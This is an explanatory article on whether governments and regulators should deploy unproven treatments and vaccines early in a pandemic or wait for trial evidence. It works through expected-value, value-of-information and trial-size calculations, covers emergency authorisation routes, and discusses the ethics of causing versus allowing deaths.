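# Deploying unproven interventions early or waiting for full evidence during a pandemic

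## Kinds of evidence and the choice between acting and waiting

When a new disease spreads, governments and doctors usually have something that might help long before anyone has tested it properly, such as a drug sold for another illness, a vaccine left over from an earlier outbreak, or an experimental product that has worked in monkeys. They can use it now, hold it back until trials report, or do something in between. Waiting means that people die whom the product could have saved, if it works. Early use of a product that does nothing or does harm injures people, ties up staff and money, and can make a proper test impossible afterwards.

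In spring 2020, several researchers noticed that countries that routinely give newborns the tuberculosis vaccine BCG were reporting fewer COVID-19 cases than countries that do not. There were also signs from experiments in animals and people that BCG affects the immune system in ways beyond protecting against tuberculosis. Factories were already making it, and a health minister could have started offering it to adults that month. The World Health Organization (WHO) advised against this. *Emergency use of unproven clinical interventions outside clinical trials* (Mastroleo, Upshur and colleagues, 2022) sets out the reasons as part of WHO's guidance on the subject. Countries differ in their populations, how much they test and how far their epidemics have run, and any of these differences could produce the same pattern. Diverting doses to adults would also leave newborns open to severe tuberculosis.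 Two trials in health workers were under way, and WHO chose to wait for results. In 2023, the researchers behind BRACE, a large trial in health workers, reported that BCG had not lowered the risk of COVID-19 compared with a placebo.

BCG against COVID-19 was an unproven intervention, which Mastroleo and colleagues define as one without enough evidence of safety or efficacy for regular use in a health system. The definition applies to a particular use of a substance. Aspirin for a headache and aspirin to prevent a heart attack are two interventions, and good evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Likewise, a vaccine licensed against one virus is unproven against related viruses. The category ranges from a malaria pill that someone has tried on infected cells to a vaccine one trial short of approval. WHO's guidance rules out products whose risks plainly exceed any benefit, such as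 the industrial bleach that some people drank against COVID-19.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Laboratory and animal studies come first. They can show that a product affects the pathogen, suggest a starting dose and reveal obvious toxicity. They predict effects in patients poorly. For example, a drug that stops a virus from multiplying in a dish may never reach the necessary concentration in a human lung.

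For vaccines, the immune response provides an intermediate kind of evidence. Researchers can measure antibodies within weeks of an injection, without waiting for anyone to fall ill. If earlier trials have established what antibody level goes with protection, these measurements are strong evidence of whether a vaccine works. With a new pathogen, nobody knows that level yet, so a good response is only weak evidence that the vaccine will protect people.

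Human trials then traditionally run in three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the product to a few dozen people to find a tolerable dose and see the common reactions. In phase 2, they enrol hundreds, refine the dose, and look for immune responses or early signs of benefit. In phase 3, they test whether the product prevents illness or death. For a vaccine, this usually means following several thousand people through their normal lives for long enough to see whether the vaccinated fall ill less often than a control group (Joi, 2020, *How do vaccine challenge trials ensure the benefits outweigh the risks?*).

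A trial can isolate an intervention's effect mainly because it has a control group, or control arm. Epidemics rise and fall on their own, most patients recover whatever their doctors do, and people who seek out a new vaccine tend to differ from people who avoid it. People in the control arm go through the same weeks of the same epidemic but receive a placebo, standard care, some other product, or a promise of the same product later. A randomised trial assigns people to arms by chance, so apart from the intervention, the arms should be alike in everything that matters, including things nobody thought to measure. The comparison of countries with and without BCG lacked random assignment, so other differences between the countries could have affected the result.

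The result of a vaccine trial is its efficacy, the proportional reduction in disease:

efficacy = 1 − (risk in the vaccinated arm ÷ risk in the control arm)

Suppose each arm of a vaccine trial has 10,000 people, and 100 fall ill in the control arm against 20 in the vaccinated arm. Efficacy is 1 − 20/100, or 80%. If each arm had only 100 people and the risks were the same, researchers would expect one case in the control arm and most likely none in the vaccinated arm, too few to draw any conclusion. This is why phase 3 trials are large and why they depend on the disease continuing to spread. If an outbreak ends early, even a well-designed trial can have too few cases to measure efficacy.

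Effectiveness is the same reduction in ordinary use, and it is often lower than in the trial. Some clinics store doses badly, some people get the second injection late or miss it, frail patients who were left out of the trial receive the product, and the virus changes. Researchers usually estimate effectiveness by comparing people who did and did not take the product, without randomisation, so the two groups may again differ in other ways that affect the result.

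Rare harms also appear during use after release. By a statistical rule of thumb, if a harm has not occurred in *n* people, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 in *n*. If none of 30 phase 1 volunteers has a serious reaction, a rate of one in ten is still possible. With 3,000 vaccinated people the limit falls to about one in 1,000, and with 15,000 to about one in 5,000. A harm that affects one person in 100,000 will almost certainly go undetected in every trial, but would mean hundreds of cases in a country that vaccinates tens of millions. Waiting for phase 3 does not remove that risk, because such a harm can be detected only through large-scale use with safety monitoring.

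People who decide on incomplete evidence can make two kinds of error. They can adopt an intervention that does not work or does more harm than good (a false positive), or they can reject or delay one that works (a false negative). A delay counts as a false negative even if the intervention is eventually approved, because people who fell ill in the meantime went without it. Requiring stronger evidence makes false positives rarer but false negatives more common, so how much evidence to require depends on how much harm each error would do for the disease in question.

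### The options, and two ways of being fast

There is a range of options between releasing an intervention and waiting for full evidence, though public argument tends to present only the two extremes. WHO's early advice on convalescent plasma, the antibody-carrying part of blood from recovered patients, covered several of these options. Mastroleo and colleagues reproduce the advice, in which WHO strongly recommended giving plasma within randomised trials. If randomisation was not feasible, hospitals could give it under a standard protocol matched to the treated arm of an existing trial and record outcomes chosen in advance. If that was not feasible either, they should at least document what happened to patients and keep blood samples from donors and recipients for later study.

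More generally, an authority facing an unproven intervention has four main options:

- Wait. This avoids the harms of a bad product, but it buys knowledge only if somebody is actually running the trial. Waiting while nobody tests anything has the costs of delay and no return.
- Deploy only inside a trial. Some people get the product at once and everyone learns from the comparison. The controls go without, at least for a time, which is hard to defend to them if the disease is often fatal and the early data look good.
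- Deploy to the people at highest risk, with follow-up. They stand to gain most, so a given chance of side effects is easier to justify. One version is ring vaccination, in which teams vaccinate the contacts of each confirmed case and often the contacts of those contacts. Follow-up can pick up striking harms. It is much worse at showing benefit, since the people who got the product were in more danger to begin with.
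- Deploy to everyone. If the product works, no other option saves as many people as quickly. It also uses up the potential controls.

Mastroleo and colleagues warn that once an unproven intervention is in wide use, starting or finishing a proper evaluation becomes difficult and sometimes impossible. Patients who can get a drug from their own doctor have little reason to join a trial in which they might not receive it. An authority can move from a trial to general release in a day, but it may never manage to move back. This is some reason to start with a trial, even for people who are optimistic about the product. How strong a reason depends on how many people die in the interval, a calculation for the next section.

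"Faster" is ambiguous in these debates, which causes much confusion. It can mean doing all the same tests, but sooner or side by side. A developer can recruit for phase 3 while phase 2 is still running, build a factory before the results are in, and send the regulator data in instalments. The main downside is financial, because a failed candidate leaves a useless factory. Volunteers also face a modest added risk, since more of them will have had the product by the time an early trial reveals a problem.

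The other way to act early is to accept fewer or weaker tests, such as antibody levels instead of illness prevented, two months of follow-up instead of a year, or animal data instead of phase 3 trials. This leaves researchers knowing less about the intervention, and money cannot recover that knowledge later if the trial no longer has a control arm. The two approaches are often combined, as they were in the COVID-19 vaccine programmes, but objecting to weaker evidence is no reason to object to building a factory early.

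Human challenge trials do not fit either heading well. Researchers vaccinate consenting volunteers and then deliberately infect them instead of waiting for chance exposure. Joi reports that a well-designed trial could shorten vaccine development by months. To limit the danger, researchers can recruit only young, healthy people; in 2020, about 0.6 to 1% of people in their twenties needed hospital care for COVID-19. But the trial then measures efficacy only in those who need the vaccine least. The 2020 proposal therefore paired it with a placebo-controlled study of short-term safety in a group such as older people or those with existing illnesses, with at least 3,000 people in the vaccinated group. By the rule of thumb above, that study could have ruled out only harms more common than about one in a thousand.

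### Legal routes to emergency use

Regulators have several ways to release a product before the evidence is complete. These differ in how much evidence they need and whether they require anyone to keep collecting it.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can issue an emergency use authorisation after the health secretary declares that circumstances justify it. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) gives four criteria. The threat must be able to cause a serious or life-threatening disease. The totality of the evidence must make it reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective". The product's known and potential benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks. There must be no adequate, approved and available alternative, although an approved product in short supply can count as unavailable. The "may be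 effective" standard is lower than the one for ordinary approval, and FDA will consider animal and laboratory results as well as trials.

This gives the agency wide discretion. Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) count more than 400 COVID-19 authorisations between February 2020 and early March 2021, based on very different kinds of evidence, for ventilators, tests, drugs, vaccines and equipment for decontaminating masks. A patient can therefore infer little from an authorisation about how well the product was tested. FDA can ask for far more evidence than the statute requires, and it has good reason to do so for a vaccine that millions of healthy people will take.

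The authority can also outlast the crisis, because the declaration behind it does not depend on a formal public health emergency, according to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization*. FDA's *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products; Availability* (2025) announced in October that the agency had withdrawn the authorisations of three COVID-19 vaccines. The remaining COVID-19 authorisations for drugs and biological products lapse on 29 June 2027, according to FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* page. The declaration for medical devices ends on 26 December 2026, according to ASHE's *HHS to end emergency authorization for COVID-19 drugs, medical devices*, a notice for hospital engineers. The authority is still in use. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) records a new declaration, effective 31 August 2026, for treating acute pain in military casualties.

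Expanded access, a separate American route, lets patients with a serious disease and no comparable alternative receive a product outside a trial while it is still under investigation. FDA must find that the potential benefit justifies the potential risk and that the access will not interfere with the trials needed for approval. The four criteria for emergency authorisation do not include this protection for trials. FDA can attach conditions, such as monitoring for adverse events, and its guidance encourages but does not require developers to run controlled trials alongside an authorisation or instead of one.

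The European Union has relied on the conditional marketing authorisation, a formal licence that carries conditions. The European Commission can grant one before comprehensive clinical data exist if the product is likely to meet an unmet need, its benefits outweigh its risks, and the benefit of having it immediately outweighs the risk from the missing data. The company must be likely to supply those data later, and it must finish its studies or start new ones. The licence lasts one year and can be renewed. In an emergency, the Commission can also grant it with incomplete laboratory or manufacturing data.

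On 25 November 2026, the European Parliament approved a reform that adds a temporary emergency marketing authorisation, which is closer to the American model. The test is whether the product "could be effective" and whether its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. Unlike its American counterpart, the authorisation requires the EU to have recognised a public health emergency, and it expires when that recognition ends. The Commission may require further studies by a deadline. The regulation enters into force on 23 December 2026 and most of it applies from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a research network for children's medicines. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses products for the Commission, plans to use the years until then to prepare guidance and new procedures, according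 to its *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*. Europe would still use conditional licences in a 2027 pandemic unless the emergency provisions apply earlier than most of the others.

Many countries lack the staff to assess a new vaccine quickly. WHO runs the Emergency Use Listing for them and for the UN agencies that buy on their behalf. Its experts review the available data on the quality, safety and efficacy of an unlicensed vaccine, drug or diagnostic test and decide whether to list it for a limited time. The manufacturer commits to completing the product's development. Each government still decides whether to authorize a listed product.

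WHO's framework for monitored emergency use of unregistered and experimental interventions (MEURI) sets ethical conditions but does not give legal permission. It dates from the West African Ebola outbreak, when, according to Mastroleo and Smith (2020), a WHO advisory panel argued that doctors could ethically offer individual patients experimental treatments outside trials under certain conditions. The current version has twelve criteria. They require, among other things, that no satisfactory proven intervention exists and that research cannot start immediately. Laboratory or animal studies, at minimum, must support the intervention, and a qualified scientific committee must judge its balance of risk and benefit favourable. Its use must not delay necessary trials or divert resources from ordinary care. Patients must consent, an ethics committee must approve, and doctors must collect and share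 the data. Mastroleo and colleagues add that nobody may use the framework as a pretext for avoiding a feasible trial.

In principle, WHO's framework for monitored use does more to protect the gathering of evidence than emergency authorisation does. But Mastroleo and colleagues acknowledge that unproven treatments spread rapidly during COVID-19, often without meeting the framework's criteria. WHO treats monitored use as patient care that incidentally yields data, whereas Schaefer argues in *If it walks like a duck* (2024) that it is research. If Schaefer is right, patients who receive an unproven drug this way should have the protections of research participants, and there is less room for a category between treatment and trial than WHO supposes. The framework can cover ring vaccination, but it leaves mass vaccination with a new vaccine to separate guidance because the consequences for public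 health are so different in scale.

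## Weighing early deployment against delay

Suppose a government could give a preventive treatment to ten million people today, or wait 12 weeks for a trial to report. The disease is killing 1,000 of them each week. Advisers think the treatment has a 60% chance of working and that, if it works, it will prevent 60% of deaths. The expected gain from acting now is:

lives saved = chance it works × share of deaths it prevents × deaths per week × weeks of waiting

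The expected number of lives saved by early use is 0.6 × 0.6 × 1,000 × 12, or 4,320. This is an average, since early use will save either 7,200 people or nobody.

The treatment might also harm recipients. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it kills one recipient in 100,000. Among ten million people that would be 100 deaths, so the expected number of deaths is 10. After subtracting these, acting now still saves an expected 4,310 more lives than waiting. Even 10 slightly overstates the harm of acting early, because a trial would almost certainly miss so rare an effect. If the treatment worked, the government would give it to everyone after the trial and the same number would die then. Waiting avoids those deaths only if the treatment fails, so acting early adds only about four expected deaths.

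The balance depends heavily on how many people are dying each week, so it can change for the same treatment during an epidemic. At 100 deaths a week the gain falls to 432 lives, and at 10 a week to 43. Below about 2.3 deaths a week, the expected harm of 10 lives is larger than the gain, and the government should wait.

### What it costs to lose the trial

So far the trial has gone ahead whatever the government does. Now suppose that mass use makes the trial impossible. If the treatment works, little is lost. If it fails, as it has a 40% chance of doing, a trial would have shown this by week 12, and researchers and factories would have switched to another treatment that prevents half of deaths. Without the trial, people keep trusting the failed treatment, and the better one arrives 26 weeks later. The expected loss is 0.4 × 0.5 × 1,000 × 26, or 5,200 lives, which makes waiting the better choice.

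| Option | Lives saved by acting early | Deaths from the treatment | Lives lost for want of evidence | Balance against waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone, trial still possible | 4,320 | 10 | 0 | +4,310 |
| Treat everyone, trial impossible | 4,320 | 10 | 5,200 | −890 |
| Randomise half the population | 2,160 | 5 | 0 | +2,155 |

The benefit of treating early and the harm from losing evidence both grow in proportion to weekly deaths, so the harm remains about a fifth larger than the benefit whether the disease kills 100 people a week or 10,000. The argument that we cannot wait for a trial because people are dying is therefore weaker than it sounds, since people will also die later if nobody finds out that the treatment is useless.

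Randomising half the population to receive the treatment would probably keep more than half the expected gain without losing any of the evidence. With five million people in each arm, the control arm would have about 500 deaths in the first week, and the treated arm about 200 if the treatment worked, a gap too large to be plausibly due to chance. If officials could confirm the result and extend the treatment to everyone after three weeks, the expected gain would be 3,780 lives, most of the gain from immediate release. The practical obstacles are that people must accept a lottery for something they may already believe in, and officials need records that link who received the treatment to who died. Where there are too few doses for everyone, allocating the first doses by lottery leads to no more deaths than first come, first served, but to more deaths than starting with those at highest risk.

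Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, also recommends splitting a population between treatments, but with a different argument. Giving everyone the same treatment risks a large error if the other is better. Splitting the population guarantees some error but limits its size, much as a diversified portfolio does for an investor. The argument requires no probabilities and rests on a rule called minimax regret, explained in the next section.

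### The value of information

The 5,200 lives in the example are what decision theorists call the value of information. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) defines the expected value of sample information as a difference:

value of a trial = expected outcome of the best decision after seeing its data − expected outcome of the best decision now

A trial has value in this sense only if some result would change what the government does. In the example, the trial has a 60% chance of confirming the treatment, which the government would have used anyway, and a 40% chance of changing the decision, which would save 13,000 lives over the following 26 weeks. The trial therefore saves an expected 5,200 lives. This assumes that it always gets the answer right, so a real trial is worth somewhat less. By the same reasoning, enrollment should stop when the next group of patients would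 add less value than it costs.

The health economist Karl Claxton brought this approach into decisions about new medical products. In *The irrelevance of inference* (1999), he argued that a health system should adopt whichever option has the better expected outcome, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. Uncertainty matters to the separate decision of whether to pay for more research. A treatment with a 60% chance of working can be worth adopting and still need a trial. In *Informing a decision framework* (2012), Claxton, Palmer and colleagues applied the approach to NICE, which advises the English health service on which treatments to fund, and considered when it should recommend a technology only alongside research.

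However, adoption and research can interfere with each other. Eckermann and Willan (2007), in *Expected value of information and decision making in HTA*, compare three options for a product that looks good but uncertain: adopt it, adopt it and run a trial, or delay it and run a trial. The value of adopting and running a trial depends on being able to reverse the adoption. If withdrawing a product is expensive, decision makers will withdraw it less often and gain less when they do, so the trial is worth less to them. Their sequel, *The option value of delay in health technology assessment* (2008), shows that when adoption is irreversible, the value of the trial's information must exceed its cost, including the benefit that patients forgo while they wait, for delay to be the better choice. In the paper's example, the value is 5,200 and the cost is 4,310, so delay is better.

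Waiting comes out only slightly ahead. It is right only if release would lower the chance of getting a usable answer by more than 83 percentage points (4,310 ÷ 5,200). The government should release the treatment if a trial begun before release had even a one-in-four chance of finishing afterwards, or if the trial was unlikely to finish anyway. Brueckner, Titman and colleagues (2018), in *Performance of different clinical trial designs to evaluate treatments during an epidemic*, report that most of the trials planned during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–2016 reached no conclusion before it ended. A health ministry that holds back a treatment for such a trial may neither release the treatment during the epidemic nor learn whether it works.

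In *Making Drug Approval Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty*, Dijk, Krijkamp and colleagues (2024) applied value of information to real decisions about antibody drugs for hospital patients with COVID-19, chiefly tocilizumab, which reduces inflammation. For each new trial result from September 2020 to December 2021, they asked which of four options was best at that point: approve the drugs, authorise them while running another trial, allow them only in trials, or reject them. They valued a year of healthy life at $100,000. They then measured how much worse three decision methods did than the option their model favoured once it had later data on patient numbers.

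On 9 January 2021, the pooled trials showed 19% fewer deaths among treated patients, but the estimate was uncertain enough that the drugs might have had no effect. In the model, the best option was to authorise them and run another trial. FDA authorised tocilizumab on 24 June. Keeping the drugs inside trials in January was worth an estimated $16 billion less than the best option, the largest loss that Dijk and colleagues attribute to FDA's choices. Deciding by the pooled results and their statistical significance would have lost far more, up to $269 billion, because that rule would have released the drugs after the first few trials, when the best option in the model was research alone. Deciding by value of information, using only the forecasts available at the time, would have lost at most $2 billion.

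The comparison favoured value-of-information modelling. Dijk and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark was itself such a model, and they allowed no time for building one, although the first for COVID-19 appeared only in March 2022. They also assumed that reversing an authorisation would have no cost and that hospitals could still recruit 2,500 patients for a trial after the drug was authorised. If either assumption fails, their figures overstate the case for early authorisation. Their finding that decisions came too early under one rule and too late under another is more secure.

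### Irreversible choices

Economists have studied a similar problem in decisions about land. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, asked when a government should clear a forest whose value it does not yet know. Because the government can clear the forest later but cannot restore it once cleared, preserving it has an extra benefit, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* defines this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a prospect of learning something, so delay has no such value if nobody is going to study the forest.

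Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, set out the arithmetic with two periods. Developing now brings a certain benefit *B* in the first period. In the second, development turns out good with probability *p*, or bad, with a loss *L*. If the developer waits and learns which is true, it can develop in the good case and hold off in the bad one. The good case drops out of the comparison, because the developer collects that benefit either way. Immediate development is right only if

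*B* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

The pandemic example has the same form. *B* is the 4,310 lives saved by acting at once, 1 − *p* is the 40% chance of failure, and *L* is the 13,000 lives lost if a rival intervention is delayed. The government should wait because 4,310 is less than 5,200, which is 40% of 13,000. If *B* were 6,000, it should act even if the decision were irreversible. Arrow and Fisher stressed that irreversibility is a cost to weigh against benefits and does not rule out acting.

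Two features of an epidemic weaken the analogy with the forest. The first is that waiting is also irreversible. The OECD makes this point about climate change, where money spent on controls cannot be recovered, but neither can a stable climate if controls come too late. A forest loses nothing while officials deliberate, but no trial can help the patients who die in those 12 weeks. These also tend to be the people whom treatment would have helped most. *Waiting Buys Exactly Two Moments* (2026) examines a planner who watches a population to learn how risk is distributed in it. Each further period of watching reveals exactly two more "moments" of the distribution, summary figures such as its average and spread. But the people whose losses supply this information are those at highest risk. By the time the planner can rank the population more accurately, many of the people at the top of the ranking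 have already been lost. The basic formula, which treats every week of waiting alike, does not account for this.

The other difference is where information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that arrives independently of development from information that only development can produce, such as whether drilling will find oil under the seabed. Information of the second kind strengthens the case for acting now. A trial can show whether a treatment works without a general release, so the argument for delay holds on that question. Very rare harms are more like the second kind, because they show up only in large-scale use. Even so, a limited release may be enough to detect them. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, closely monitoring 300,000 recipients, or 3% of the population in the example, would rule out harms more common than one in 100,000.

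### How many patients to put in a trial

If a trial is worth running, someone must decide its size. In 1963 the statisticians Frank Anscombe and Theodore Colton each treated this as a problem with a fixed number of patients, the "patient horizon". There are *N* patients in all, including those in the trial. Doctors give two treatments to *n* of them, half each, and then give everyone else whichever did better. Too small a trial may pick the wrong treatment for everybody who follows, while too large a trial gives the worse treatment to half of a great many people. If the worse treatment causes *d* extra deaths per patient, then

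expected extra deaths = *d* × [*n*/2 + (*N* − *n*) × chance of picking the wrong treatment]

Suppose there are 10,000 patients, of whom 30% die on one treatment and 20% on the other, so that *d* is 0.1. The usual normal approximation gives these results:

| Patients in the trial | Extra deaths in the trial | Expected extra deaths afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 121 | 126 |
| 200 | 10 | 49 | 59 |
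| 450 | 22 | 7 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 50 | under 1 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0 | 500 |

The best trial here enrols about 450 people, and randomising everybody is the worst choice. *N-of-1 Trials in Pediatric Oncology* points out that half the patients would then receive the inferior treatment, no better than if every doctor had guessed, and no patients would be left to benefit from the answer.

In practice, nobody knows the difference between the treatments beforehand, so the designer averages over the plausible differences. *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* (Stallard, Miller and colleagues, 2016) shows that the best trial size then grows roughly with the square root of the patient population, so a population 100 times as large needs a trial only about ten times as large. One example is a vaccine against Hib, a bacterium that causes meningitis, for the 108,000 Navajo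 children expected over 20 years. The best design gives 3,162 children the vaccine and 1,585 a placebo, together about 4% of the total. More children get the vaccine because the designers already expect it to work.

A trial may not be worth running for a very small population. *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial* models a new treatment that is already viewed favourably, and finds that when fewer than 3,000 patients stand to benefit, the best trial size is zero and doctors should simply use the treatment. Slow results have a similar effect. Chick, Forster and Pertile (2016), in *A Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Model of Sequential Experimentation with Delayed Response*, find that whether to experiment at all depends on the benefit expected beforehand and on how long each patient's outcome takes to appear. An outbreak can quickly put a trial in this position, because the results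 can only help patients who fall ill after they arrive and before the outbreak ends.

Trials designed this way are often smaller than conventional ones. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) describes work by Manski and Aleksey Tetenov on trials just large enough to keep the expected loss from a wrong choice below a level that matters to patients. These need far fewer people than trials that must meet the usual standards of statistical significance, but they produce more false positives. In one example from Stallard and colleagues, a treatment no better than break-even would have a 39% chance of being adopted after a trial of about 100 patients. That is tolerable if the only consequence is using a treatment about as good as the old one, but much less so if adopting it ends the search for a better one.

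Researchers have also tried to reduce the number of trial patients who get the worse treatment by assigning more new patients to whichever arm is doing better. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* describes an early attempt with ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood of critically ill babies. The method assigned 11 babies to ECMO, all of whom survived, and one to conventional treatment, who died. Most of the babies received the treatment that appeared better, but with only one in the control arm, the result persuaded so few people that researchers ran a second randomised trial.

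### Guesses, growth and shared risk

The formula depends on the treatment's chance of success, which is usually a guess. If the trial can go ahead regardless, acting early is right when the treatment has more than about a 0.14% chance of working, so an adviser's estimate could be far off without changing the decision. If early release would stop the trial from going ahead, the break-even chance is 64%. The example assumed 60%, and nobody can reliably tell 60% from 65% for a new drug in the second month of an epidemic. A government in that position should focus on preserving the trial, because the decision would then depend much less on the guess.

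People close to a treatment also tend to overestimate its benefit. In the blog post *This one's important*, the statistician Andrew Gelman describes a doctor who was planning a COVID-19 trial in spring 2020. The doctor assumed the drug would raise survival by 25 percentage points and called this conservative, while admitting that the drug might not work at all. On that assumption, 126 patients would be enough. Detecting a 10-point gain, which would still make the drug excellent, would take nearly 800, and the doctor saw no need for a trial that large. Gelman objects that a drug that saves a quarter of patients could just as well save a tenth, since patients differ. Optimism compounds in the formula because it multiplies two guesses. If both 60% figures should have been 40%, the gain drops from 4,320 lives to 1,920.

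The assumption that weekly deaths stay constant is also unrealistic. Suppose they double every four weeks until the trial reports, then level off at 8,000 a week. About 37,000 people die during the wait, and acting early saves about 13,300 of them in expectation. But the deaths from a rival treatment arriving late rise to 41,600, because most deaths now occur after the trial reports. If weekly deaths instead halve every four weeks, early use saves about 1,980 lives and the lost evidence leads to only about 155 deaths. So if the treatment protects only those who take it, a growing epidemic can strengthen the case for a trial, while a shrinking one can strengthen the case for immediate use.

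If a vaccine also blocks transmission, the benefit of starting early can be several times what the formula gives, because the formula leaves out the later infections that each prevented infection would have caused. If infections double every four weeks, the chain that starts from one infection today will be eight times as large by week 12. Evidence on transmission usually arrives later than evidence on illness, so the estimate of this effect also begins as a guess.

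Forecasts are not much help in predicting how infections will rise and fall during a pandemic. In January 2021, according to the figures that Dijk and colleagues used, forecasts implied that 139,000 Americans would be hospitalized with COVID-19 after the two months that a new trial would take. The actual number was about three million. Using that number instead of the forecast did not change the best option on that date, but it raised the ideal size of the new trial from 6,900 patients to more than 10,000.

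Dislike of large losses is not automatically a reason to delay, because deploying early and waiting both risk many deaths at once. A dangerous treatment endangers everyone who takes it. Suppose the treatment in the example also has a 1% chance of killing one recipient in 1,000. The expected toll is 100 deaths, far fewer than the 4,320 expected from waiting, but it reflects a 1% chance that a single decision kills 10,000 people, most of whom had been healthy. Many people would accept a somewhat higher expected toll to avoid such a gamble, and the loss of trust in other vaccines could cause further deaths. But a government that waits accepts a 60% chance that 7,200 people will die for want of a treatment that worked.

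Deploying the treatment in stages offers some protection. If 100,000 people receive it first, a harm that kills one in 1,000 would cause about 100 deaths, and someone would probably notice if these came soon after the dose. Pausing for two weeks to look for such a harm before treating everyone else would cause about 710 expected deaths and prevent 99, so the pause would do more harm than good on these numbers. But no real campaign reaches ten million people in a day, so officials can monitor the first recipients while others wait their turn, with almost no added delay. This monitoring would not detect a harm that takes months to appear.

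### Harm done and harm allowed

All these calculations treat a death from the treatment and a death from the disease as equal, but many people think they are not. The philosopher Philippa Foot argued that a driver hurrying to rescue five people may pass by one other person who needs rescue, but may not run somebody over to get there in time. On this view, people have a stronger claim against being killed than they have to being saved. Someone who dies from a vaccine might never have caught the disease, and officials brought about the death by acting, whereas in an unchecked epidemic the virus causes the deaths.

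James Rachels disputed the moral distinction between killing and letting die in 1975 with a pair of cases. One man drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Another plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already drowning and stands and watches. The second man seems no better than the first, which suggests that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter morally in itself. Defenders of the distinction reply that both men are so wicked that the cases hide a difference that matters elsewhere.

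Regulators are hard to describe as bystanders. An agency that forbids a treatment stops willing doctors from giving it to willing patients, which is closer to holding back a rescuer than to failing to attempt a rescue. Dijk and colleagues likewise treat not deciding as an active decision to keep things as they are. The agency can answer that nobody yet knows whether the treatment works, and that its approval is useful to patients only because it sometimes refuses.

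Whether the distinction between causing and allowing deaths changes the decision depends on the numbers. In the example, a government would have to count each death it caused as worse than 432 deaths it allowed, and few people hold a view that extreme. At 10 deaths a week, a weight of a little over four would be enough, and plenty of people might accept that.

Another argument is based on each person's prospects instead of on totals. Before anyone knows who will be harmed, the treatment adds about one in a million to the average person's risk of death and removes 432 in a million over the 12 weeks. If everyone faced the same risks, each person would have reason to accept the treatment, and it would be odd to protect people from something they would all choose. But risks are rarely so equal in an epidemic. For a child with a thousandth of the average risk from the disease, the treatment removes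 less than 0.5 in a million from the risk of death and adds about one in a million. If such children take it anyway to protect their grandparents, they bear a risk for the sake of others, and Foot's objection is at its strongest. The objection is weaker when the treatment is voluntary and people know the odds, though small children cannot consent for themselves.

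## How strong the evidence must be before acting

In March 2020, doctors in China reported a randomised trial of the HIV drugs lopinavir–ritonavir in 199 adults in hospital with severe COVID-19. Within 28 days, 19 of the 99 patients who received the drugs had died, compared with 25 of the 100 who received standard care alone. The death rate was 5.8 percentage points lower with the drugs, but the trial was so small that the true effect could plausibly have been anything from a 17.3-point reduction to a 5.7-point increase. The researchers reported observing no benefit, and a US government panel advised doctors against using the drugs outside trials.

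The usual rule in medicine is to adopt a new treatment only if the result in its favour is statistically significant. Researchers call a result significant if, were the treatment to do nothing, chance would produce a difference at least as large less than 5% of the time. Half of that 5% covers results in which the new treatment looks worse, so doctors who follow the rule will adopt a useless treatment after about 2.5% of the trials that test one.

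This rule fixes the rate of false positives in advance, but the rate of false negatives depends on the trial's size and can be very high. Manski and Tetenov (2020), in *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs*, calculate that if lopinavir–ritonavir really cut the death rate from 25% to 20%, a trial of this size would fail to show it 87% of the time. Doctors would then carry on as before, so the rule favours existing practice. If hospitals had been giving everyone lopinavir–ritonavir, the same rule would have required significant evidence before they stopped. Deferring to standard care makes sense when it is known to work well, but in March 2020 standard care for COVID-19 was a few months old and largely untested.

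### Choosing whatever did better in the trial

Manski and Tetenov propose the empirical success rule, under which doctors choose the treatment with the better average outcome in the trial, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. Doctors following this rule after the March trial would have chosen lopinavir–ritonavir.

They compare the two rules by their regret, the gap between the outcome of the option chosen and that of the best option. They assume a death rate for each treatment and calculate the probability that a trial would lead doctors to choose the worse one. Multiplying that probability by the difference in death rates gives the expected regret. The table shows the results for a trial the size of the Chinese one, assuming 25% of patients die on standard care.

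| Death rate on new treatment | Usual rule: wrong choice | Usual rule: extra deaths per 1,000 later patients | Empirical success: wrong choice | Empirical success: extra deaths per 1,000 later patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 5.7% | 5.7 |
| 30% | 0.3% | 0.2 | 20.4% | 10.2 |
| 20% | 86.8% | 43.4 | 21.2% | 10.6 |
| 15% | 57.4% | 57.4 | 4.2% | 4.2 |
| 10% | 18.9% | 28.4 | 0.3% | 0.4 |

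The usual rule almost always prevents the use of a harmful treatment, but it leads to many deaths when the treatment works. The empirical success rule leads to the use of harmful treatments more often, but those mistakes cause far fewer deaths than the mistakes it avoids.

Nobody knows the true death rates, so Manski and Tetenov repeat the calculation for every possible pair of rates and find the worst case. They call this maximum regret the rule's near-optimality, because it measures how far the rule can fall short of always picking the better treatment. With 100 patients in each arm, maximum regret is 71 extra deaths per 1,000 patients for the usual rule and 12 for the empirical success rule. The usual rule would need about 4,000 patients in each arm to match the empirical success rule's 12. In slides on the same work, they report that the usual rule's maximum regret is 250 times greater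 when the new treatment is better than when it is worse. These worst cases involve death rates above 45%, much higher than in the Chinese trial, but the table shows a similar gap at realistic rates.

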